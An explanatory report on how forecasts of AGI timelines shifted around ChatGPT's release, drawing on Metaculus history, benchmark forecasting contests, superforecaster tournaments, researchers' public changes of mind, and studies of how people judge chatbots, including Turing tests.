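| 2025, before October | May 2027 | April 2030 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Early 2026 | June 2028 | September 2032 | Metaculus, Longterm Wiki |
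| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

From early spring 2022 to spring 2023, the predicted date for weakly general AI moved nearly 17 years earlier. About 14 years of that shift, or 85%, had occurred by the end of October 2022. The share would be larger if counted from the 2047 peak. The predicted date for the stricter question moved about 26 years earlier, with 17 of those years coming before ChatGPT.

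Nine days after ChatGPT came out, New Savanna concluded that the release had moved the weak date little, if at all. At the end of October the date had been some time in 2028, and it was now 30 October 2027, between two and fourteen months earlier. By late March 2023 it had fallen to about 2025. In mid-2026 the community prediction was back to 3 September 2027, less than two months earlier than it had been in ChatGPT's second week.

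The stricter question is a better candidate for a lasting effect. Its date moved from 2040 to about 2033 between the end of October 2022 and 24 March 2023, and every later reading in the table lies between 2030 and 2033. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in those five months, and the readings don't show how much of the seven-year shift is due to each.

Astral Codex Ten lists three developments from the weeks around the drop in spring 2022: DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same amount of computation. It calls these a doubtful explanation for the halving of the expected wait, from twenty years to ten, because they seemed no more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. It suggests that another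 possible cause was a despairing post about humanity's chances by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He had just published it on LessWrong, a forum read by many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus, and it frightened people although it contained little new about dates.

Newcomers may have contributed too. According to another comment under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, about 60 people joined the question within a few days, an increase of about 20%. If they had shorter timelines, their forecasts alone would have moved the median. The same commenter pointed out that the date had been as early as 2032 in November 2020, so the first part of the fall only reversed the rise of 2021. But by June 2022 the date was three years earlier than the 2020 low.

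### A line through the forecasts

Gabriel Mukobi, commenting under Chris_Leong's post in 2023, plotted the history of the stricter question and fitted a straight line to it. The predicted date was falling by 5.5 years for every year that passed. If that continued, the predicted date would eventually meet the current date, and he calculated that this would happen on 9 October 2025. In decimal years, his line was

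D(t) = 2025.77 + 5.5 × (2025.77 − t)

where t is the day of the forecast and D(t) is the date it gives for AGI. Mukobi presented the crossing point as what would follow from similar updating in future, but it is easy to read as a forecast of AGI, and a bad one.

The line fitted the latest data badly. On 24 March 2023, t was about 2023.23, which gives a D(t) of 2039.7, while the community prediction was about 2033. A single line through the whole series averages the slow rise of 2021 with the steep fall that followed, so it fits neither. When Mukobi refitted it using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the line fell by 16 years per year and the crossing moved to 31 October 2023. Fetching the data again for the first fit had already moved the crossing from June to October 2025.

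Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, saw an upside-down V in the plot, with the turn at about December 2021. The timing was puzzling to Gwern because Chinchilla, PaLM and other models could have explained a turn in February 2022 or later, but nothing comparable had come out in December. A commenter called dsj replied that the data were too noisy to pick out a month, and instead saw one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a near plateau, which would leave no steady decline to extrapolate. Neither of them placed the break at ChatGPT's release.

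There is also a problem of principle. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 30% and is certain to raise it to 50% next year. Then whatever justifies that certainty justifies 50% now. For a consistent forecaster,

P(today) = the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is

so a past fall in the expected date gives no reason to expect another. Crowds are not perfectly consistent, and one that reacts slowly to news can drift in a predictable direction for a while. Mukobi's trend might have been weak evidence of such a lag. It could not say when the lag would end, and it measured people's opinions rather than the progress of machines.

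Forecasters had tried a year earlier to predict how their own platform's forecast would change, with poor results. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what AGI date the site's best forecasters would give on that day. When the question closed in late April 2022, the median answer was May 2035, but the top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. Some of the 81 participants had probably entered a guess long before and forgotten it. Three weeks after the crossing date of Mukobi's line, Metaculus users expected general AI in June 2033.

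### The surprise of June 2022

A contest from 2021 is useful here because it was about test scores, and a frightening blog post can't change those as it can opinions about AGI. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the contest from Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

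In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's predictions with the results. On MATH, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score reached 50.3%, a gain more than seven times as large as expected. On MMLU, the starting score was 44%, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. Forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt had thought their longer-range forecast for MATH, just over 50% by 2025, was surprisingly bold.

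The MATH result was partly due to luck. It came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but he expected that the MATH score would have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a separate MATH prediction without that limit. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

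The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on mathematics and exam questions, the two benchmarks that language models were tackling, but somewhat overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the machine. The large errors came to light five months before ChatGPT's release.

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt registered predictions for June 2023 and compared them with those on Metaculus. A year later, systems built on GPT-4 held the records on both MATH (69.6%) and MMLU (86.4%). *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, and that Metaculus did slightly better than he had. People who took the June surprise seriously had therefore roughly anticipated GPT-4's results on these tests four months before ChatGPT's release. Hypermind's forecasters, by contrast, missed the MMLU result badly for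 a second time.

This is the best evidence that well-informed forecasters had little left to learn from ChatGPT, but it covers only what exams measure. Someone could predict a score of 86% on MMLU and still be astonished by a conversation with the model. Planned Obsolescence argues that many experts failed to foresee what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, particularly in reasoning and programming, even after the benchmark surprises of 2022.

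### Forecasts from either side of the release

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was, by accident, close to a before-and-after test of ChatGPT's effect on forecasts. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. The Institute then sent them a follow-up survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and ChatGPT came out while people were answering it.

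In the tournament itself, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, while the median expert said 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, rising to 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100.

The follow-up defined AGI differently, as a world in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour or has changed things as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance of happening by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. These figures are lower than the Bostrom ones, but the two questions describe different events, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT lengthened timelines. The only question worded the same way in both rounds was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100.

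| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | Tournament | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters' estimate barely moved and the experts' fell. The experts' fall probably means little, because many people in the follow-up had not answered this question in the tournament. The tournament also offered rewards for good forecasts, and the follow-up did not. Hadshar shows that answers within the follow-up were inconsistent by more than the superforecasters' estimate changed. They put the probability of explosive growth at 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the probability cannot be lower for the later date. The comparison is too crude to detect a modest effect of ChatGPT, though it would probably have shown a dramatic effect on superforecasters.

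Samotsvety's forecasters did shorten their timelines. Samotsvety (2023) published new estimates after a meeting on 21 January, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. The group defined AGI as an AI that passes an adversarial Turing test against a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The eight forecasters' average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their individual 50% dates ran from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. In autumn 2022 the group had given a probability of 32% by late 2042 on a similar question. Its probability of AGI within about twenty years had therefore risen from roughly a third to a half in a few months, though the group described the change as "a bit".

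The group gave three reasons. Its members had had more time to think. They had come to rely less on general statistical rules for how often a long-awaited technology arrives, and more on imagining AI progress year by year. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest systems, while watching others build applications on them and Microsoft negotiate to invest billions more in OpenAI. Using a chatbot fits under the third reason, but the group didn't name ChatGPT in its explanation or say how much each reason contributed.

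### Whose opinions these were

None of these groups is a representative sample. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who forecast AGI tend to be people who already think it important. This can change the predicted date considerably. The tournament's "advanced AI" had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, program and learn Montezuma's Revenge. It did not have to build a model car, so Hadshar ranks it as easier than Metaculus's stricter question. Yet on 31 October 2022 superforecasters predicted it for 2060, while Metaculus users predicted the harder target for 2040. Who was answering affected the date at least as much as anything that happened in the following year.

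The Metaculus crowd also changed over time. The question on weakly general AI had about 20 forecasters in early 2020, 747 in spring 2023 and 1,800 by mid-2026. Different subsets of forecasters answer related questions, and their forecasts are not always consistent. In mid-2026 the community expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI and the stricter form of general AI 38 months after it, although the stricter form should be easier to reach than superintelligence.

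Herding is harder to measure. Metaculus users can see the community prediction before they enter their own. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. They may have learned from each other's arguments or deferred to each other. The spread among domain experts, who went through the same process, grew by 35%, though there were only nine of them. One commenter on Planned Obsolescence's article suspected that people who do well in tournaments gradually learn to defer to other superforecasters because that usually works.

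These limits affect the predicted dates more than the timing of the revisions. Selection could make Metaculus users expect AGI too soon, but their April revision still could not have been a reaction to a chatbot released in November. Selection does limit who the finding applies to. The machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' surveys revised their forecasts only after the summer of 2022, when the Metaculus dates had already fallen sharply. An anonymous commenter under Chris_Leong's post plausibly explained such a delay by saying that people who had used GPT-3 early knew what was coming, while everyone else had heard the same breathless claims about IBM's Watson and had to use the technology themselves to see that it worked this time.

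Superforecasters may have shortened their timelines even more recently. In the tournament, their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. But by spring 2026, on a narrower question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

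## Individual accounts: who changed their timelines and why

Surveys and forecasting platforms record when predictions changed, but few record why, so the best evidence about reasons comes from people who publicly explained their change of mind. These accounts can show that something changed a person's mind, but not how often it did so. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, both named ChatGPT among their reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, was impressed first by a Google model and later by GPT-4, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a long series of advances. Some people who had used GPT-3, or who already expected AGI soon, did not change their timelines after trying ChatGPT.

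### A bet against short timelines

Barnett's account is the most useful of these because his earlier view was on record and he had bet money on it. In the spring of 2022, an online post gave a greater than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones, including a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They offered to bet that no more than one of the seven would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at odds of 3 to 1 in their favour. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 for 2026, and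 Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 for 2030.

Months before ChatGPT's release, Barnett began to doubt that he would win the bet. After the surprise result on MATH that summer, he cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He also downloaded the test and found that a large share of its problems needed only routine calculation. The previous record had come from a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and he moved his median for AGI by only a few years. In a note dated 4 November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, he said he would probably lose. But the note links to a post from December, so he may have edited it later.

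Barnett published that post, *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), five days after ChatGPT came out. It gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI (TAI), with 2035 as the most likely year. He defined TAI as growth in the world economy of more than 30% in a year, or an event of similar importance. He later said his median for a change on that scale had previously been about 2070, so he had brought it forward by about 23 years.

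The reason he listed first was about reasoning. Barnett had expected language models to struggle with long chains of inference, in which every step takes some thought and one mistake can ruin the result. Using the models, ChatGPT included, persuaded him that this was about as hard as summarising a document or following a plot, and he already thought models were getting good at those. He had five other reasons:

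- He had built a mathematical model of TAI timelines. Its median was 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition.
- He had thought more about how AI could speed up AI research.
- He had underestimated the gains from larger models, and how soon companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
- Almost everyone else was shortening their timelines.
- He now expected regulation to delay TAI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

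Only the argument about reasoning, and perhaps the change in other people's opinions, had much to do with ChatGPT. Even there, Barnett did not think GPT-3.5 had brought major new abilities, and he put the change down to "my own prior state of ignorance". He explained to a reader that he had tried to converse with GPT-3, but he had never been good at writing prompts, and its replies were often incoherent or superficial. ChatGPT showed him that the underlying model was near the top of the range he had thought possible. He called this a stronger update than almost anything else he had seen from a language model.

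GPT-4 changed Barnett's forecast less. He conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, although he did not think he had strictly lost. Its average on MMLU was high enough, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December. Barnett found that he had misjudged almost every milestone. He had thought that random guessing on MMLU would score 20%, when it scores 25%, and he had not known that a program could pass the tests in APPS without being correct. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still defended. Yet his median for TAI stayed at 2047. In December he had tried to allow for an impressive GPT-4, and he thought regulation or war could delay the transformation of society long after the software was good enough.

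According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett later argued the other side, for short timelines, in a discussion at Epoch AI, a research group. He gave a median of 2035 to 2040 for economic growth above 5%. That is a much lower threshold than 30%, so the earlier date doesn't by itself show that he had changed his timeline again.

### Hinton, jokes and digital copies

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. The University of Toronto reports that he told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. CBS recorded the interview on 1 March, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), and OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks later. When Hinton left Google that May, he said GPT-4 in particular had made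 him realise how intelligent machines could become. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes him as saying he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have started the change, unless Hinton had already encountered it through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had used GPT-4 since February. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* dates the start of the change to 2022. It is also hard to say how far his timeline moved, because he gave two ranges for his old view and their lower ends differ by ten years, perhaps because one was for general-purpose AI and the other for AI that surpasses people. Both ranges are also recollections, whereas Barnett's bet was public before he changed his mind.

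Google's PaLM, from April 2022, is a better candidate for the start. Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he was shocked when PaLM explained why a joke was funny. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says he had always used explaining a joke as a criterion for real understanding, and he recalls that Google had chatbots that could do it before OpenAI did. He also argues that a model can't predict words well without understanding them. Hinton's case supports the idea that apparent understanding shortened timelines, but the system that seemed to understand was PaLM, not GPT-3.5, and he could see it because he worked at Google.

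His second reason came from hardware. Early in 2023, Hinton was trying to work out how an analogue computer could run a large language model on 30 watts, about as much power as a brain uses, instead of megawatts. The work convinced him that digital computers can share what they learn far better than brains can, as he explains in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Engineers can make many exact copies of a digital model and give each a different part of the data. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change, the copies pool the changes, and every copy then has what any of them learned. People can only produce sentences and hope that the listener's brain adjusts. Hinton had assumed for 50 years that making computers more like the brain would make them better. He now thought digital intelligence was a better form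 of intelligence and would overtake people sooner than he had expected.

Hinton already knew that companies had trained networks on many machines at once for years, so his argument did not rest on new evidence from a particular chatbot. It gives a reason to think that machines will eventually know more than people, but little indication of when. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also saw GPT-4 beginning to reason with common sense, which is more relevant to the timing.

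Hinton's later forecasts have changed less than news coverage suggests. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he gave a 50% chance of AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, then remembered that this had been his guess a year earlier and changed it to 4 to 19. Counted from the year of each guess, both ranges run from roughly 2028 to 2043, and the 20 years he had mentioned in March 2023 also end in 2043. PPC Land (2025) called the range of 4 to 19 years a significant acceleration. It also reported a clearer change, that by April 2025 Hinton saw a good chance of superintelligence within ten years. He pointed to models that reason in written steps and to AI agents, which can act in the world as well as answer questions. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

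Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he said that by 2021 AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images. In the 2024 interview he said this would take another five to ten years. He admitted that he had been wrong, partly because medicine adopts new tools slowly and partly because he had overestimated short-term progress.

### Bengio and Hofstadter

Bengio attributed more of his change of mind to ChatGPT. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He said that he and Hinton were among the researchers who had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and who now believed it could be a few years or decades away. Paying ChatGPT users had by then had access to GPT-4 for four months, so his remark covers both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It is reasonable to say that ChatGPT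 changed Bengio's timeline, but not to attribute the whole change to GPT-3.5.

Bengio's views on danger changed along with his views on dates. In the spring of 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause. In May, according to AI Business, he said he had seen no solid argument against risks as large as those Hinton feared, but warned that too much fear could be paralysing. Neither the letter nor the remark contains a forecast. By September 2026 Bengio and Hinton had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes their appeal to governments. Barnett had listed the same possibility, which doesn't depend on how well a model converses, among his reasons in 2022.

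Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had started with a longer timeline than either of them. He had thought it would be hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind existed. He also had first-hand experience of GPT-3. In a June 2022 essay for The Economist, he described how it confidently answered absurd questions, such as when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

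A year later, Hofstadter said in an interview that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. He described computers getting better and better at translation, then answering difficult questions intelligibly, and even writing poetry, but did not single out one model. Translation had improved a great deal well before ChatGPT. He compared his fear to terror of an oncoming tsunami. He was still critical of the models' output, and that July, in The Atlantic, he called an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice a travesty.

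Hofstadter had tried GPT-3, looked for its weaknesses and found them, but he still changed his mind within about a year. His case counts against the view that people revised their timelines only because they had never tried GPT-3. He may have been responding to new abilities, or he may have learned that his questions had shown GPT-3 at its worst.

### People who kept their dates

In his December post, Barnett noticed two exceptions to the general shift. People who already expected AGI within 5 to 15 years had not changed their timelines, and neither had a few others, such as the economist Robin Hanson. ChatGPT gave people with short timelines little reason to change them, because someone who expects AGI in ten years should also expect good chatbots well before then.

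One reader who replied to Barnett kept a median estimate between 2032 and 2042 after ChatGPT came out, but became more worried. The reader had hoped that progress would require a new method for models to generate their own training data, one that might also make AI safer. ChatGPT made them think that an ordinary language model with some fine-tuning and a longer memory might be enough.

People who had used earlier models reported something similar. In another online discussion, one user wrote that ChatGPT had not changed their estimate much because they had seen other language models, but that it made short timelines feel "a lot more real". Another user's timeline for AGI had hardly changed, but they now expected narrower AI to transform society sooner, beginning with homework and exams. In conversation, people could easily mistake reactions like these for shorter AGI timelines, even though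 the estimates had barely changed.

At the other extreme, a participant in the discussion of Barnett's post had much longer timelines than most LessWrong readers and put significant probability on AGI never arriving. This participant argued at length with Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 had published a year-by-year story of AI progress up to 2026. His median for AGI was then about 2029. They largely agreed about what ChatGPT could do in 2022, and a better chatbot conversation would not have settled their disagreement. The sceptic thought ChatGPT was useful for brainstorming and easy programming, but argued that repeating desirable phrases was not understanding and that such models would remain limited to short, supervised tasks. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to understand in every sense that matters for behaviour, and to speed up AI research enough to bring AGI soon afterwards.

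Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, has long thought human-level AI will take much longer than most AI researchers expect. He has pointed out that bursts of alarm about automation recur every few decades. On that view, widespread excitement about a chatbot is weak evidence that human-level AI is near, because earlier machines caused excitement too.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was well put together but not particularly innovative. That spring he also rejected Hinton's fears, arguing that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate others. This argument addresses danger rather than how soon superintelligence might arrive, but LeCun also disagreed with Hinton about AI's abilities. Hinton told Digital Watch's audience in 2024 that he thought AI was really intelligent already, whereas LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent. LeCun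 left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds AI to model the physical world, which he considers a better route than language models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. That May he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. ChatGPT's confident mistakes fitted his view that language models have no reliable grasp of facts. In 2025 he still held that making them larger would not be enough for AGI.

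Sceptics now have to answer different evidence than in 2022. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that very long timelines would require AI revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that people who use AI every day are unlikely to be mistaken about its value. Marcus or LeCun could reply that a useful product need not be a step towards AGI. Still, spending is a harder test of a model than a first impression, because customers can stop paying.

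Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, changed his mind about AI agents, apparently for practical reasons. He called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). An easier interface probably doesn't explain the change, since Karpathy had never needed a chat window to find out what a language model could do.

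Future accounts of changed timelines should be easier to check. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares median estimates that named researchers, including Bengio, Kokotajlo and Besiroglu, gave at several points between 2023 and April 2026. Such records reduce the reliance on memory that makes Hinton's shift so hard to measure.

### Should a better interface change a forecast?

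One of Barnett's readers was confused that so many people saw ChatGPT as progress. The reader thought it only helped people discover what skilled prompt writers could already get from GPT-3. If so, one could object to shortening a timeline because of ChatGPT, since the date of AGI depends on what AI can do and how fast it improves, and adding a chat interface doesn't change either.

Barnett replied that he had not known what GPT-3 could do. His forecast had started from too low an estimate of present abilities. He had resisted a similar argument that summer, when someone pointed out that existing models must have been capable of much of the new score on MATH. Barnett answered that the problems were easy. The other person thought he should shorten his timeline anyway, because he had not known that the models could solve them.

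Some readers also disputed the premise that only the interface had changed. One reported that ChatGPT could handle causal puzzles that text-davinci-002 had often got wrong. But the disagreement is worth working through on the assumption that the underlying abilities had not changed.

Take an invented forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that language models face a strong barrier to reasoning. If the barrier exists, she expects AGI in 2065 on average, and if not, in 2040. Her overall mean is

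0.6 × 2065 + 0.4 × 2040 = 2055

She then has a long, coherent conversation with a chatbot. She thinks the probability of seeing this is 0.3 if the barrier exists and 0.9 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the barrier should now be

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.54 ≈ 33%

and her mean date falls to about 2048. The model may have had this ability for two years. She moves seven years because she has only just found out.

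Suppose her colleague has the same beliefs about the barrier, but had already coaxed similar conversations out of GPT-3 and taken them into account. He expected coherent dialogue from ChatGPT whether or not there is a barrier to harder reasoning, so the two probabilities are equal, and neither his belief nor his date changes. The objection therefore applies to him but not to her. This is why Barnett and the experienced users could react so differently to the same chatbot without either being mistaken.

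The result depends heavily on the 0.3 probability given to such a conversation if the barrier exists. A sceptic would say that a model can chat fluently and still fail at long chains of inference, so the conversation is nearly as likely with the barrier as without it. If the probability is 0.8 instead, the forecaster's belief in the barrier falls only from 60% to 57%, and her mean date moves by less than a year. She needs evidence from outside the conversation to judge whether fluency is a good test of reasoning.

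A single discovery can also explain only a limited change in a forecast. If the forecaster completely stopped believing in the barrier, her date would move 15 years earlier, to 2040. Barnett's median moved about 23 years, and he had several other reasons for the change.

Forecasters can also update too far. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI requires a score of 100 on an ability scale. A forecaster believes that GPT-3 scored 20 in 2020 and that scores rise by 2.5 points a year, which puts AGI in 2052. In 2022 ChatGPT scores 50. If he attributes the whole difference to two years of progress, he will think scores are rising by 15 points a year and expect AGI in 2025. But if GPT-3 could have scored 45 all along with better prompts, the rate is still 2.5 points a year, and the date is 2042. In that case, learning that he had underestimated GPT-3 justifies moving his forecast ten years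 earlier, rather than the 27 years he would get by mistaking that discovery for rapid progress.

Barnett's remark that almost everyone else was shortening their timelines carries a similar risk of counting the same evidence twice. If ten people change their timelines after using the same chatbot, their agreement is closer to one observation than to ten, and an eleventh person who has also used it has already taken most of their evidence into account. Barnett said he had adjusted for the bandwagon effect but did not say by how much.

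## Studies of how people judge a chatbot's understanding

A good conversation with a chatbot is useful evidence for a forecaster only if people's impressions depend on what the model can do. Experiments show that impressions also depend heavily on how the model expresses itself. People trust an answer more when it comes with a longer explanation, and judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human twice as often when researchers had told it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Fluent English alone was not enough to pass for human, since judges picked GPT-4o no more often than ELIZA. Most of these studies measured judgments related to understanding, such as whether people trusted an answer or thought the model seemed human, and none of them connects those judgments to anyone's AI timeline.

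### Longer explanations and trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They showed 301 people in the United States questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some participants saw answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and others saw answers from a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the MMLU answers, so they had to rely on the explanations.

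A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it picks, which users don't normally see. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5's probabilities put 75% of the pairs in the right order, while the confidence of people who had read its explanations did so for 59%. The model's probabilities were a fair guide to when it was right, but its explanations conveyed very little of this information to readers.

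Participants also overestimated how often GPT-3.5 was right. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it sounds, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the model's range of confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Anyone who judged it by its performance on ordinary questions would probably have overrated it on these.

A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the model's answer the same and changing only the explanation. The model had to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, they put 54% of pairs in the right order after long explanations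 and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

The stated confidence also had a strong effect, although the researchers had dictated it. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, participants' ratings were noticeably more accurate. So people interpret expressions of doubt sensibly, but a chatbot's default style gives them few signs of how confident the model is.

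The result on length matters for ChatGPT because its trainers had preferred longer answers, as OpenAI acknowledged at launch. RLHF therefore encouraged length, which raises readers' trust without helping them spot mistakes. But trusting an answer is different from believing that the model understands. Someone could rate LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, as 99% reliable without thinking that it understood gravity.

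### Turing tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his version, the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run several versions of the test with language models.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, recruited players through social media. In each game, a player chatted for up to five minutes with a person or a program and then decided which it was. Players judged real people to be human in 66% of games and ELIZA in 22%. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than ELIZA, at 20% with its best prompt. GPT-4's results ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, though the worst prompt had only 18 games. In most comparisons, telling the model to make more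 spelling and grammar mistakes raised its score.

The second test was better controlled. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) paid 500 people to play one game each and assigned their roles at random. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompt, adapted from the best-performing one of 2023, with instructions to play a young person who was concise, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes, didn't take the game seriously and didn't know much about maths.

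| Partner | Judged human, 2023 | Judged human, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% (best prompt) | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 50% (best prompt) | 54% |
| Real people | 66% | 67% |

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024 could easily have arisen by chance, although with only about 100 games per model, the test could have missed a modest difference. Jones and Bergen had expected GPT-4 to do better. Its greater knowledge gave it little advantage in a game where it was prompted to hide that knowledge.

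It is unclear why GPT-3.5 improved so much between the two tests. The prompt is not the obvious explanation, because GPT-3.5 passed only 14% of 28 games with the original version of it in 2023. The 2024 test used a newer version of GPT-3.5 and paid judges who were playing for the first time, whereas many of the 2023 players were volunteers who played repeatedly and got better with practice.

Neither test recreates the experience of people who tried ChatGPT in November 2022. A Turing test measures whether a machine can pass as human, but ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to a machine and were impressed anyway.

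### GPT-4.5 and the effect of a persona

Jones and Bergen first released the best-known result, from a version of the test closer to Turing's own, in March 2025. The published paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes 1,023 games in which a judge chatted on a split screen with a person and a program at the same time. After five minutes at most, the judge had to say which one was human. The judges were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

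Some of the models received only a basic prompt, which said that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. It also included the game's instructions and some recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program, rather than the person, as the human.

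| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
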